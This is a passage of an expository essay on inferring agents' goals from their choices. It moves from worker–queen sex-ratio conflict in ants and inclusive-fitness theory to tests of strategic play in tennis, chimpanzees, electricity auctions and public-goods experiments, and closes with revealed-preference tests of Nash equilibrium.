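Worker control thus predicts that colonies will specialise in one sex according to how often the queen mated, a pattern called split sex ratios. Queen control predicts no such difference. Sundström (1994), in *Sex-ratio bias, relatedness asymmetry and queen mating frequency in ants*, found that workers' investment in *Formica truncorum* shifted with how often the queen had mated, as worker control predicts. Sundström and Ratnieks (1998), in *Sex-ratio conflicts, mating frequency, and queen fitness in the ant Formica truncorum*, report that workers in a Finnish population rear mostly females under a singly mated queen and mostly males under a multiply mated one. Keller, Sundström and Chapuisat report that in this species and its relative *Formica exsecta*, colonies of multiply mated queens produced mostly or only males.

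The workers' choices reduce some queens' fitness. According to Fjerdingstad and colleagues, Sundström and Ratnieks found that multiply mated queens had 1.37 times the fitness of singly mated ones, because their workers reared more males. When a population has more females than is best for a queen, she gains more fitness from males. If the workers' behaviour served the queen's goal, they would rear males for singly mated queens too.

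Bourke (2015), who defends the theory, reviews this and later evidence in *Sex investment ratios in eusocial Hymenoptera support inclusive fitness theory*. He cites two experiments that directly changed the workers' relatedness and shifted investment in the predicted direction. In one, Ulrich Mueller removed queens from the nests of a small social bee, so that a daughter took over egg-laying. The remaining workers then reared nieces and nephews, to whom they are equally related, instead of sisters and brothers, and the bias towards females weakened.

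Bourke also describes how workers get the outcome they favour. In some ants they destroy part of the male brood, and in others they feed more of the female larvae so that they become queens. Destroying brood wastes the food the colony has already used to raise it, so it is hard to explain as benefiting everyone in the nest.

Workers do not always get the sex ratio they favour. A queen can withhold sperm from more of her eggs and so lay more males, or lay female eggs that are likely to develop into workers. In one species Bourke discusses, queens varied the share of male eggs and workers then killed some of the males. A ratio between 1:1 and 3:1 may therefore reflect a contest between two agents, and an observer who fitted a single goal to it would describe neither agent's goal. Other cases do not fit the theory. Bourke acknowledges split sex ratios that nobody has explained, and Brown and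 Keller (2000), in *Colony sex ratios vary with queen number but not relatedness asymmetry*, found that sex ratios in *Formica exsecta* colonies varied with the number of queens but not with the workers' relative relatedness to females and males.

The biologists Edward O. Wilson and Martin Nowak have proposed that the ratio serves the colony as a whole. In their view, the colony's goal is to send out as many young as possible that will find a mate. Since most ants mate only once, the colony would do best to raise equal numbers of young queens and males. Queens are heavier, so equal numbers mean more investment in females. If a queen takes three times as many resources to raise as a male, this goal predicts the same 3:1 investment as the workers' goal.

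Bourke's main objection is that such a ratio would not be stable if, as Wilson and Nowak hold, the queen controls it. By Fisher's argument, a queen does best when the population invests equally in the two sexes, so she would gain by producing more males, which take fewer resources to raise, even though some of them would never mate. The colony goal also doesn't explain why the number of times a queen mated should matter. Trivers and Hare's data offer a further test. Their counts ranged from less than one male for every two females in one species to more than eight males per female in another, which is far from equal numbers even allowing for small samples.

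### Slaves, parasites and selfish chromosomes

The queen and her workers are relatives, but behaviour can also serve an agent unrelated to the animal that performs it. Enslaved *Leptothorax curvispinosus* workers feed males and females equally, whereas workers in their own nests strongly favour their sisters. A biologist who had watched only the slaves might conclude that this species gains nothing from favouring sisters. Trivers and Hare suggest that when the slave-making began, slaves still produced a 3:1 ratio, and that selection then favoured slave-making queens that could bring it back to 1:1. Selection did not favour slaves that resisted this change, because neither ratio affected any of their relatives.

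The same reasoning works less well for *Psithyrus* bumblebees, which invade the nests of other bumblebees, destroy the larvae and use the host's workers to help rear their own young. If the invading queen controls investment, the ratio of investment in females to males should be 1:1, but Trivers and Hare report about 2:1. Part of the excess may arise because they weighed only autumn *Psithyrus* females, which are fatter than the spring females they mostly used for the host species. On these data, the host workers' behaviour does not clearly match the parasite's goal.

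A chromosome can also produce a misleading sex ratio. Some males of *Nasonia vitripennis* carry a small extra chromosome in their sperm called PSR, short for "paternal sex ratio". Soon after fertilisation, PSR causes the loss of all the father's other chromosomes, leaving the egg with the mother's single set plus PSR. Wasps with a single set develop as males, so an egg that would have become a daughter becomes a son that carries PSR. Biologists call such elements selfish because they spread at the expense of the rest of the genome. PSR is an extreme example because it destroys the rest of the father's genome in every generation.

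A female who mates with a PSR male has almost no daughters. An observer who knew Hamilton's theory but not PSR might infer that she had laid a very small second brood on an occupied host, where producing only sons would be best. If she had been alone, the observer would probably conclude that she was not maximising her descendants. Either conclusion could be wrong, because she may have fertilised exactly the share of eggs that the theory predicts. The observer could find the cause by mating her sisters with males that lack PSR, as long as sperm was plentiful in both cases.

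In another wasp, *Leptopilina boulardi*, a virus changes the mother's choice itself. Females lay their eggs in fruit-fly larvae, and only one wasp can emerge from each larva. Uninfected females usually avoid larvae that already contain an egg. In 2003, Julien Varaldi and colleagues reported that an inherited infection, later identified as a virus, makes females much more willing to add a second egg. According to game theory, adding a second egg can also benefit an uninfected wasp when unused hosts are scarce, so an observer who knew only about the wasp might infer stiff competition or an inability to recognise used hosts. Comparing infected and uninfected females under the same conditions rules out both explanations. Showing that the behaviour benefits the virus takes separate evidence, because sick animals often behave oddly in ways that help nobody. In this case, the evidence is that the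 virus can spread from one young wasp to the other inside a shared host.

### Which quantity does evolution lead individuals to maximise?

Trivers and Hare assumed that a worker's behaviour maximises her inclusive fitness. Whether evolution generally produces such individuals is a mathematical question on which biologists still disagree, partly because inclusive fitness has more than one definition. The common definition adds an individual's own offspring to its effects on relatives' offspring, weighted by relatedness. Hamilton's original definition also subtracts any of the individual's own offspring that exist because of help from others. *Organisms aim to maximize inclusive fitness* (2019), a news report from the University of Jyväskylä, explains that this subtraction is unworkable for an animal like a queen bee, which could not reproduce at all without her workers. The report describes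 work by Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions, who argue that the common definition is the right one for traits that many genes shape together.

In *Fitness maximization*, Birch distinguishes four claims that people often confuse. Natural selection might maximise the average fitness of a population or the fitness of each individual given its options, and either claim might be about the equilibrium a population reaches or the direction in which it changes. None of these claims implies another. Inferring a goal from settled behaviour depends on the claim that individuals maximise their fitness at equilibrium, which can be true even when average fitness is low, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma between Hamilton's two mothers.

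Alan Grafen's "Formal Darwinism" project is the most ambitious defence of that claim. It seeks mathematical links between changes in gene frequency and individuals that choose the best available option. His models assume that there is no mutation and that each gene in a parent has a fair chance of reaching the offspring, which excludes elements like PSR. In these models, selection can favour no further change if and only if every individual has the trait that maximises its inclusive fitness.

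Birch accepts the proofs but thinks Grafen's informal summaries overstate them. His example is the sickle-cell gene, which protects people with one copy against malaria but gives people with two copies sickle-cell anaemia. Where malaria is common, the gene's frequency can stop changing while many people still lack the best available trait. Grafen's definition does not count this as an equilibrium, because selection still favours malaria resistance. It does count a population in which everybody has one copy, even though the next generation would include people with two copies and people with none. Peter Hammerstein offers a different defence, that new mutations eventually remove such genetic obstacles. Birch replies that they may not do so before the environment changes.

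In *When do individuals maximize their inclusive fitness?*, Lehmann and Rousset (2019) interpret Grafen's 2006 model as one in which an individual's inclusive fitness does not depend on what others do. On that reading, the model would not cover social behaviour in any broad sense, which would seriously limit its use for inferring goals from games.

### When relatives' payoffs do not simply add up

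The usual formula can fail, as in this game between two siblings. Helping lowers an individual's reproduction by 5 units and raises its sibling's by 20. If both help, they partly duplicate each other's work and each loses another 4. The table gives an individual's own payoff in these units.

| | Sibling helps | Sibling does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **Help** | 11 | −5 |
| **Do not help** | 20 | 0 |

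Suppose each individual inherits its strategy, and the sibling of an individual with a rare strategy has the same strategy with probability ½. In a population of helpers, everyone gets 11. A rare non-helper gets 20 if its sibling helps and 0 if its sibling does not, for an average of 10, so selection removes it. In a population of non-helpers, everyone gets 0, while a rare helper averages ½ × 11 + ½ × (−5) = 3 and spreads. Evolution therefore leads to helping.

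An individual that maximises inclusive fitness in the common sense maximises its own payoff plus half its sibling's. If its sibling helps, it scores 11 + 5.5 = 16.5 by helping and 20 − 2.5 = 17.5 by refusing, so it would refuse. The formula gives the wrong answer because of the duplicated work. Without that loss, each sibling would get 15 when both help, so helping would score 22.5 and refusing 17.5, in agreement with selection.

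Suppose an observer watches the helpers and tries to infer how much they value each other. If an individual weights its sibling's payoff by w, helping is its best response only when 11 + 11w is at least 20 − 5w, so w must be at least 0.56. The observer would conclude that the siblings care about each other more than their relatedness justifies, although selection favoured helping at a relatedness of exactly one half.

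Samir Okasha and Johannes Martens studied symmetric two-player games between relatives in 2016. They found that individuals evolve to act as if maximising inclusive fitness when costs and benefits are additive, but not always otherwise. A goal that does work in the sibling game gives half weight to the payoff an individual would get if its sibling acted the same way, and half to the payoff it gets given what its sibling actually does. Helping then scores 11 and refusing scores ½ × 0 + ½ × 20 = 10, as selection requires. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull introduced this goal in 2013 and compared it to Kantian morality because it involves considering what would happen if everyone did the same.

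### Why there is no simple goal in general

Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015), in *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, looked for a goal that would work far more widely. In their model, the population is divided into many small patches, and offspring either stay in the patch where they were born or move to another. A strategy is uninvadable if every rare alternative eventually dies out. They asked whether uninvadable strategies are also the ones individuals would choose in a Nash equilibrium if each were maximising some goal of its own.

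They tried two natural candidate goals. One was an individual's own fitness plus that of its neighbours, weighted by relatedness. The other was its own fitness averaged over the chances that its neighbours use the same strategy. Neither worked in general. In one of their examples, with two individuals per patch and little movement between patches, the uninvadable strategy was not an equilibrium for individuals with the first goal. In another, the equilibrium strategy for that goal could be invaded.

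If a new kind of helper makes its relatives more likely to survive on the patch, its descendants will have more relatives around them than other individuals' descendants do. How often a helper meets another helper then depends on what earlier helpers did. Selection acts on the lineage's success over several generations. An individual's goal defined over the people and payoffs of one generation cannot generally capture that success.

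There are exceptions. If offspring disperse completely, so that neighbours are unrelated, individuals act as if maximising their own fitness. If individuals interact within families and selection does not alter relatedness, they act as if pursuing the Kantian goal from the sibling game.

A more general result holds when selection is weak, meaning that differences in behaviour have only small effects on reproduction. Relatedness then stays close to what it would be without selection. Lehmann and colleagues show that, if the behaviour does not affect migration, individuals act as if maximising a weighted sum of their own and others' payoffs. For two individuals on a patch, the sum has three parts: the individual's own payoff, the payoff it would get if its neighbour did the same, and the difference between its payoff and its neighbour's. The last part appears because neighbours' offspring compete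 for the same places.

The weights of the three parts depend on m, the probability that an offspring leaves its patch. In the version of the model where one adult per patch dies at a time and behaviour affects the number of offspring, relatedness is r = (1 − m)/(1 + m) and the strength of local competition is λ = (1 − m)²/[2 − (1 − m)²]. The weights are (1 − λ)(1 − r), (1 − λ)r and λ(1 − r), respectively.

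| Offspring that leave the patch | Own payoff | Payoff if the neighbour did the same | Lead over the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 10% | 13% | 59% | 28% |

These percentages, rescaled to add up to 100, show that two populations of the same species could appear to have quite different goals only because their young travel different distances. They also make the contrast between goals in the sex-ratio case less clear, because an animal that gives some weight to outscoring its neighbours may still be doing what selection on its own lineage favours.

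Lehmann and Rousset extend the analysis to populations with different classes of individual, such as queens and workers. They find that in an uninvadable population, a form of inclusive fitness is at its maximum for each class. This fitness is a property of all the carriers of a gene in that class taken together, and it depends on events in earlier generations, so no single individual controls it. Under weak selection those earlier events hardly matter, so each individual appears to maximise its own inclusive fitness, provided that the others do too. Lehmann and Rousset describe this as a first-order approximation.

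The ant prediction is better supported than the general claim, because biologists can check it without assuming that workers maximise anything. In *Worker-queen conflict and the evolution of social insects*, Oster, Eshel and Cohen derived the best investment for queens and workers from inclusive fitness and found that it agreed with a model that tracked the genes directly. Birch recommends using fitness maximisation to generate hypotheses, and not regarding them as knowledge until researchers know enough about the genetics behind the trait. An investigator comparing candidate goals would therefore first work out which strategy would resist invasion in the actual breeding system, then ask which individual goal, if any, would lead to the same choice.

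## Checking that the agent is approximately strategic

Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. An observer who assumes that every choice is a best response can still find a payoff function that fits. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating and defecting are equally good for a player who values the partner's money exactly half as much as their own, so either choice is a best response. The observer would conclude that the coin tosser is fairly generous, although the coin tosser may not care about the partner at all.

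The observer therefore needs evidence that the agent's choices respond to the payoffs. *Non-Cooperative Games* (van Damme, 2014) describes three ways agents might come to play an equilibrium. The first is reasoning. Rational players who know what a theory predicts will follow it only if the prediction is a Nash equilibrium, since otherwise at least one of them would gain by deviating. This argument is weaker when a game has several equilibria, because reasoning alone may not tell the players which one to expect. The second is learning. People who play the same game many times find out which strategies do well, and under certain assumptions, if the frequencies of the strategies settle down, they settle at an equilibrium. The third is natural selection, which makes fitter strategies more common and also leads to an equilibrium if the population settles.

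It helps to know whether an agent's strategic behavior comes from reasoning, learning or selection, because each fails in different circumstances. A person can reason about an unfamiliar game, but only after understanding the rules. A learner needs repetition and feedback. Selection prepares an animal for the conditions its ancestors met. Zollman told Carroll that game theory is least applicable to agents who don't know they have options, though he made an exception for evolution, where selection effectively replaces the agent's decision.

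### Weaker standards than exact equilibrium

Few agents play an equilibrium exactly, so researchers often use a weaker standard, near-equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than some small amount, ε, by changing only its own strategy. Two fig wasps sharing a fig can meet this standard without producing exactly the optimal number of sons, since small errors barely reduce their fitness. The standard limits how much payoff a player loses by its choice, so a near-equilibrium can be quite different from the exact prediction when very different choices give almost the same payoff.

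Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium in 1995 to describe players who make mistakes, but make expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones. In the usual version, a player picks option a with probability

P(a) = exp(λu(a)) / Σ exp(λu(b)),

where u(a) is the expected payoff from a, the sum covers every available option b, and λ measures how strongly the player responds to payoffs. The expected payoffs allow for the other players' mistakes too. A player with λ = 0 chooses at random, and as λ grows the player comes closer to always giving a best response.

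In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish player gets 1 less from cooperating than from defecting, whatever the partner does. The formula therefore gives the probability of cooperating as 1/(1 + exp(λ)), which is 50% when λ is 0, 27% when λ is 1 and 5% when λ is 3. So a selfish player who makes mistakes can cooperate quite often. The exact formula matters because a model that allowed mistakes of any kind could fit almost any choices.

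No-regret learning is a standard for behaviour over many rounds. A player's regret is what its best single action would have earned over all the rounds, given what the others did, minus what the player earned. The player learns without regret if its average regret per round falls to zero or below as the rounds accumulate. It can do this without knowing the others' payoffs. Some methods of estimating goals assume only that the agent learns this way. If both players in a two-player zero-sum game do so, the average frequencies of their choices approach an equilibrium.

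A player can still have no regret while missing an obvious pattern. Suppose an opponent alternates between left and right, and the player wins by matching. Always choosing left or always choosing right would win half the rounds, so a player who wins half has no regret, even though anyone who noticed the pattern could win every round.

### Tests where the goal is to win

To test whether agents are strategic, researchers need games in which they already know the agents' goals. They usually choose two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In these games, an equilibrium strategy is also a minimax strategy, which secures the highest payoff a player can guarantee against any opponent.

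*Nonmetric test of the minimax theory of two-person zerosum games* (O'Neill, 1987) used a card game with only two outcomes for each player, winning five cents or getting nothing. Anyone who prefers five cents to nothing has the same payoff function in this game, whatever their attitude to risk. Each player picks an Ace, Two, Three or Joker. Player 1 wins if both pick the Joker or if they pick different number cards, and player 2 wins otherwise.

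Suppose player 2 picks the Joker with probability j and splits the remaining probability equally among the number cards. Player 1 wins with probability j by picking the Joker and 2(1 − j)/3 by picking a number card. These probabilities are equal when j is 0.4, so in equilibrium player 2 picks the Joker 40% of the time and each number card 20% of the time. The same calculation for player 2 gives the same frequencies for player 1.

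Twenty-five pairs played 105 rounds each. On average, their choices and win rates almost exactly matched the predictions, but O'Neill found more variation between individuals than expected. Some picked the Joker less than a fifth of the time. One player 2 picked it in 76 of 105 rounds, so the opponent could have won 76 rounds by always picking the Joker too. The opponent picked it 35 times and won 44 rounds, a regret of 32 wins, or about 0.3 per round.

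*Testing the Minimax Hypothesis* (Brown and Rosenthal, 1990) re-examined the data and found that many players' choices depended on earlier rounds, so the averages had made the subjects look more strategic than they were. Several players responded to their opponents' past moves, which would be pointless against someone playing minimax. Play also did not move closer to minimax with experience.

### Tennis and football

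Walker and Wooders, in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, suspected that laboratory subjects had too little practice, so they studied professional tennis, where a server aims to the receiver's left or right and the receiver tries to guess which. They illustrate the game with invented numbers that resemble the averages in their data. Each entry is the server's chance of winning the point.

| | Receiver guesses left | Receiver guesses right |
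|---|---|---|
| **Serve left** | 58% | 79% |
| **Serve right** | 73% | 49% |

In equilibrium, the server aims left 53% of the time, the receiver guesses left two-thirds of the time, and the server wins 65% of points in either direction. Someone watching a real match can't see the receiver's guesses or know these four probabilities, but they can still test whether the server wins equally often in both directions. The server should, because otherwise they could win more points by serving in the better direction more often.

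Walker and Wooders recorded over 3,000 first serves from ten important matches. They analysed each server's points from the left and right halves of the court separately, which gave 40 cases, and then applied the same tests to O'Neill's 50 subjects. The table shows how many cases failed each test at the 5% level.

| | Tennis (40 cases) | O'Neill's card game (50 subjects) |
|---|---|---|
| Different win rates for different choices | 1 (2 expected by chance) | 10 (2.5 expected by chance) |
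| Order of choices not random | 5 (2 expected by chance) | 15 (2.5 expected by chance) |

The tennis players' win rates fit the theory well. Overall, servers won 64% of points after serving left and 65% after serving right, even though some served left 90% of the time and others only 20%. However, the players switched direction too often for their serves to be random, as people generally do when they try to be unpredictable.

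The win-rate test can miss fairly large departures from equilibrium. If receivers in the example guessed left half the time instead of two-thirds, servers would win 68.5% of points to the left and 61% to the right. Walker and Wooders calculate that, with 40 such cases, their combined test would detect the difference only 58% of the time. In *Nash at Wimbledon*, a later and much larger analysis of about half a million serves, about 45% of the p-values for women's first serves were below 0.05, compared with about 5% expected under exact equilibrium play. Men's win rates fit the theory better, and the women's were still much closer to it than the choices of O'Neill's subjects.

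Penalty kicks in football are a similar contest between a kicker and a goalkeeper. *Professionals play minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) found that players succeeded at statistically the same rate whichever choice they made, and that each choice was independent of the ones before. The footballers may have avoided switching too often because their penalties are usually days or weeks apart, while a tennis player may serve several times in a few minutes.

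Researchers disagree about whether professionals carry this skill into other games. In 2008 Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported that professional footballers also played close to minimax in the laboratory. In 2010 Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley tested footballers, poker players and bridge players and found that they did not play close to minimax. Strategic play on the pitch is therefore weak evidence that someone will play strategically in an experimenter's card game, and an observer should check for strategic play in the game that the inference is about.

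### Chimpanzees with touch screens

Chimpanzees can learn a game by playing it, even though nobody can explain the rules to them. In *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* (2014), Martin, Bhui and colleagues had pairs of chimpanzees press a left or right button for food. One chimpanzee, the Matcher, won if both pressed the same side, and the other, the Mismatcher, won if they pressed different sides.

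The researchers changed the Matcher's rewards across three versions of the game. In equilibrium, this should change only the Mismatcher's behaviour. Suppose a match on the left earns the Matcher three times as much as a match on the right. If the Mismatcher presses left a quarter of the time, the Matcher's average reward is 3 × ¼ for pressing left and 1 × ¾ for pressing right, so it has no reason to favour either. If the Mismatcher pressed left more than a quarter of the time, the Matcher would do better by always pressing left, and the Mismatcher would then lose every time it pressed left.

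The theory predicted that Mismatchers would press right 50%, 75% and 80% of the time in the three games, and they did so 50%, 73% and 79% of the time. Matchers pressed right about half the time in all three games, also as predicted. The Mismatchers' own rewards never changed, but someone who watched only them might think they had come to like the right button.

Two groups of people played one of the three games under similar conditions, without talking and without being told their opponents' payoffs. Their choices differed from the equilibrium frequencies by about 13 percentage points on average, compared with 2 for the chimpanzees. The gap remained when the researchers compared only the first 400 rounds. Martin and colleagues' statistical models suggest that the chimpanzees responded more strongly to their opponents' recent choices than the people did, although that analysis excludes the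 quarter of chimpanzee sessions in which an animal strongly favoured one side.

The chimpanzees' response to the changed rewards is good evidence that they were approximately strategic in these games, and it doesn't depend on comparing them with people. That comparison is less reliable because the chimpanzees played in mother-and-child pairs and may have been more used to touch screens, while the people played with strangers.

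### Electricity sellers in Texas

Firms have reasons to be strategic that laboratory subjects lack, but these are stronger for some firms than for others. In *Understanding Strategic Bidding in Multi-Unit Auctions* (2008), Ali Hortaçsu and Steven Puller studied the Texas electricity spot market, where sellers submitted hourly schedules of how much power they would supply at each price. They had data on the firms' costs and bids, so they could compare each firm's bids with those that would have maximised its profit.

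A seller that asks for a higher price earns more on each unit but loses sales to its rivals. The best balance is where

price − marginal cost = (quantity sold − quantity already contracted) / (sales lost for each $1 rise in price).

Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. The formula subtracts contracted power because the firm sells that power at a price already fixed, so a higher spot price earns nothing extra on it. A firm that sells 500 units, has contracted for 400 and would lose 10 units of sales for each dollar it adds to its price should charge $10 above marginal cost.

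Firms with a lot to sell bid close to this benchmark. Smaller firms' schedules were much too steep, so they asked too much for additional power and sold less than would have been profitable. Hortaçsu and Puller attribute this to small firms having less to gain from learning to bid well in a complicated market. An observer who assumed that every seller was bidding optimally would probably infer that the small firms had higher costs than they did, or wanted something other than profit.

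### When mistakes look like generosity

Economists who study generosity often assume that people understand a game, then infer what they care about from their choices.

The public-goods game is one of their main tools. In the version that Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, used, each of four players starts with 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to a group fund. The experimenters multiply the fund by 1.6 and divide it equally, so each token contributed returns 0.4 to every player. A player who contributes g tokens to a fund of G tokens ends up with

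20 − g + 0.4G.

A player loses 0.6 of every token they contribute, whatever the others do, so a player who wants only money should contribute nothing. But if everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 32 tokens instead of 20.

People typically give about half their tokens at first and less as the rounds go by. If they understand the game, this implies that they care a good deal about one another. Let w again be the value a player puts on someone else's money, as a fraction of the value they put on their own. Contributing a token costs the player 0.6 and gives the other three players 0.4 each, which the player values at 1.2w in total. Giving is therefore worthwhile to the player only if w is at least one half.

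A selfish player's best choice is to give no tokens, and nobody can give less, so every mistake a selfish player makes looks like generosity. A player who chose entirely at random would give half their tokens on average.

As in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the decline in giving over time fits both accounts. People may give less because others have disappointed them or because they have learned that giving loses money.

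### Separating generosity from misunderstanding

James Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments: Kindness or Confusion?*, removed the benefit of cooperating by paying some subjects according to how their earnings ranked within the group. Since one player can rise in the ranking only if another falls, giving could no longer make the group better off, and Andreoni attributed any remaining giving to confusion. He concluded that about three-quarters of subjects in the ordinary game cooperated, and that about half of these were confused while the other half understood the incentives and chose to be kind. Paying by rank may also have made people more competitive, which could reduce the giving that came from confusion.

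In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Daniel Houser and Robert Kurzban (2002) replaced a player's partners with computers and told the player so. Giving to a computer benefits nobody, so concern for the partners cannot explain it. They too concluded that confusion accounted for about half of the giving in the ordinary game.

Other economists had asked players to state in advance how much they would give for each amount the others might give. Many said they would give more if the others did, and researchers took these "conditional cooperators" to be motivated by fairness. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) found that people divided into the same types when their partners were computers. According to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, about half were conditional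 cooperators even with computer partners, and they were more likely to misunderstand the game than people who gave nothing.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin then tested the two explanations for the decline. They first had 616 participants, mostly students in Switzerland, play one round with computers that chose at random. Although giving could only lose them money, 82% gave something, and the average contribution was 41% of their tokens. The participants then played nine rounds in groups of four people. After each round, some saw only their own earnings, some saw only what their groupmates had given, some saw both, and some saw neither.

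Giving fell from 49% to 18% of people's tokens (3.6 percentage points a round) when they saw only their earnings, and from 47% to 29% (1.9 points a round) when they saw only their groupmates' choices. It fell faster when people saw both than when they saw only their groupmates' choices, although anyone who understood the game could have worked out their earnings from those choices. This is hard to explain if people were reacting only to their groupmates. When the participants played with computers again at the end, they gave less than they had the first time, and the drop was largest among those who had seen their earnings.

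At the end, the researchers asked whether a player who wants to earn as much as possible in a single round should take account of what the others give. Only 25% correctly answered no. Of these people, 49% still gave something to the computers in the final test, compared with 77% of the rest. Either some of the correct answers were guesses, or some people give to computers for reasons other than misunderstanding this part of the game.

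### The reply and the exchange that followed

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, argued that better training removes most of the confusion. Before their two experiments, participants had to answer ten questions about the game correctly. Participants then gave significantly more to other people than to computers, and the mix of behavioural types also differed. Wang and colleagues suggested that those who gave to computers may have been following a social norm. They concluded that choices in these games do reveal motivations.

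Wang and colleagues' own question about earnings supported this view. They told participants that the other members had given 30 tokens in total and asked how much to give to earn the most. At most 4% got it wrong. However, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74% in the second experiment failed the more general question from the 2016 study, which asked whether the best amount depends on what others give. They suggested that some people may think their own contribution can influence the others' in the same round. They also cited an experiment with 2,042 participants in which about 40% failed a question similar to Wang and colleagues', even after passing a quiz.

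In *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) objected that Wang and colleagues could not show that the extra training had reduced confusion, because they had no comparison group with ordinary instructions. They also noted that participants still gave substantial amounts to computers. In *Reply to Strømland et al.*, Wang and colleagues maintained that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

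Players give more to people than to computers, which is reasonable evidence that some of them care about their partners, or at least about treating them properly. But it doesn't justify inferring w from the whole amount they give to people. Giving to computers can't measure how much players value one another's money, whether it comes from confusion or from a norm. In Burton-Chellew and Guérin's experiment, participants gave 41% to computers and then just under 50% in the first round with people, so most of the early giving is weak evidence about w.

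### Practical checks

An investigator can vary the payoffs so that a selfish player's mistakes no longer look generous. In one such test, described in an article on PsyPost, researchers changed the public-goods game so that giving also earned the giver money. Selfish and generous players should both have given everything, but players made mistakes just as often, and these mistakes hurt both themselves and the group. An investigator who treated every choice as deliberate would have to conclude that these players were spiteful.

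Varying the return can also test for generosity directly, because people who care about others should give more when each token does more good. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* reports that people did not give significantly more when the return was higher, though their contributions were not random. They may have been following a rule about how much it is decent to give. If that rule ignores the size of the benefit, we cannot infer from their contributions how strongly they value it.

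Replacing the partners with machines shows how much of the behaviour would happen without anyone to help, but the wording of the instructions still matters. Fosgaard and Wengström cite an experiment by Paul Ferraro and Christian Vossler in which people gave less to computers when the instructions called contributions donations instead of investments. If people gave to computers out of a norm of generosity, we might expect the word "donation" to increase giving. The result makes more sense if some of them thought they were making a profitable investment.

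Tests of comprehension should ask people to work out the best choice, preferably in more than one way. Asking whether they understood is much less useful. In *Increasing benefits*, only 2.8% said that they had not fully understood the task, far fewer than failed the general question about earnings. An investigator can also supply the missing knowledge and see whether behaviour changes. *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* describes an experiment in which investigators told some participants which strategies maximised their own income and the group's. This had no statistically significant effect on giving, which is among the better evidence against the view that most cooperation comes from confusion about the best strategy.

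The investigator should also watch for learning and then restart the game, because someone who has learned that giving loses money should still know it after a restart. *Punctuated decline of human cooperation* examined groups outside the laboratory whose members contributed money and effort over successive loan cycles. Within a cycle, the rate of financial contributions fell by an average of 0.64% a round, but it rose by 4.24% when a new cycle began. Learning about payoffs would not by itself produce that rebound. However, members may have a selfish reason to contribute early in a cycle if doing so encourages others to contribute later. A rebound does not always show concern for partners either, since giving in the laboratory also recovers after a restart among people who know they are playing with computers.

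## Testing whether any goal at all would fit the choices

After finding evidence that the players are strategic, but before estimating their payoffs, an investigator should check whether their choices could have contradicted every possible goal. If some payoff function would fit whatever the players did, finding one that fits gives no evidence about their goals.

The easiest way to explain any set of choices is to suppose that the players are indifferent between all outcomes, since every choice is then a best response. In *General revealed preference theory*, Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2017) therefore allow only strict preferences, which have no ties.

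They also point out that there are infinitely many payoff functions, so trying them one by one can never show that none fits. Similarly, no number of white swans can refute the claim that a black swan exists. An investigator therefore needs a rule about the choices themselves that every strategic player must obey, whatever its payoffs. A single violation of that rule then shows that no payoff function fits. Chambers and colleagues prove that such rules exist for Nash equilibrium with strict preferences, even if the observer sees only some of a game's equilibria. Other economists have worked out the rules for particular kinds of game.

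### Removing options from a game

In *On the testable implications of collective choice theories* (2000), Yves Sprumont examined whether any goals would fit players' choices in games with simultaneous moves. The observer knows the players and their options but not their payoffs, and sees them play the full game and every smaller version made by removing options. If each of two players has two options, there are nine versions, including the full game, and in four of them each player has only one option.

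Let B be the set of combinations of options available in one version of the game, and f(B) the combinations that the players choose there. The choices are Nash-rationalisable if each player could have a preference ranking such that, in every version, f(B) is exactly the set of pure-strategy Nash equilibria. *The Testable Implications of Zero-sum Games* (Lee, 2011) sets out Sprumont's two conditions for this.

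- **Persistence under contraction.** If B′ is a smaller version of B, then f(B) ∩ B′ ⊆ f(B′). An equilibrium that survives the removal of other options is still an equilibrium, because the players have fewer alternatives to switch to. In addition, if only one player has a choice in B and B′ keeps at least one of that player's picks, then f(B′) ⊆ f(B). In other words, an option that the player passed over does not become a pick while an earlier pick is still available.
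- **Persistence under expansion.** f(B) ∩ f(B′) ⊆ f(B ∨ B′), where B ∨ B′ is the smallest version containing all the options in B and B′. If a combination is an equilibrium in both versions, no player gains by switching to any option in either, so it remains an equilibrium when all those options are available together.

Players in Nash equilibrium must satisfy both conditions. Sprumont proved the reverse, that whenever the choices satisfy both, some set of preferences fits them.

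Suppose the row player can choose a or b and the column player x or y. When x is the column player's only option, the row player picks a over b. When a is the row player's only option, the column player picks x over y. The combination (a, x) is therefore an equilibrium in both smaller games, and the smallest game containing both is the full game. Persistence under expansion requires (a, x) to be an equilibrium of the full game as well. If a complete list of the full game's equilibria contains only (b, y), no payoffs fit all of these choices.

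But an observer who watches the full game once sees only one outcome. If that outcome is (b, y), payoffs of 2 each at (a, x), 1 each at (b, y) and 0 elsewhere would fit everything the observer has seen. Both combinations are then equilibria, and the players have settled on the worse one. To refute Nash play, the observer would need evidence that (b, y) is not an equilibrium, such as the row player picking a over b when y is the column player's only option.

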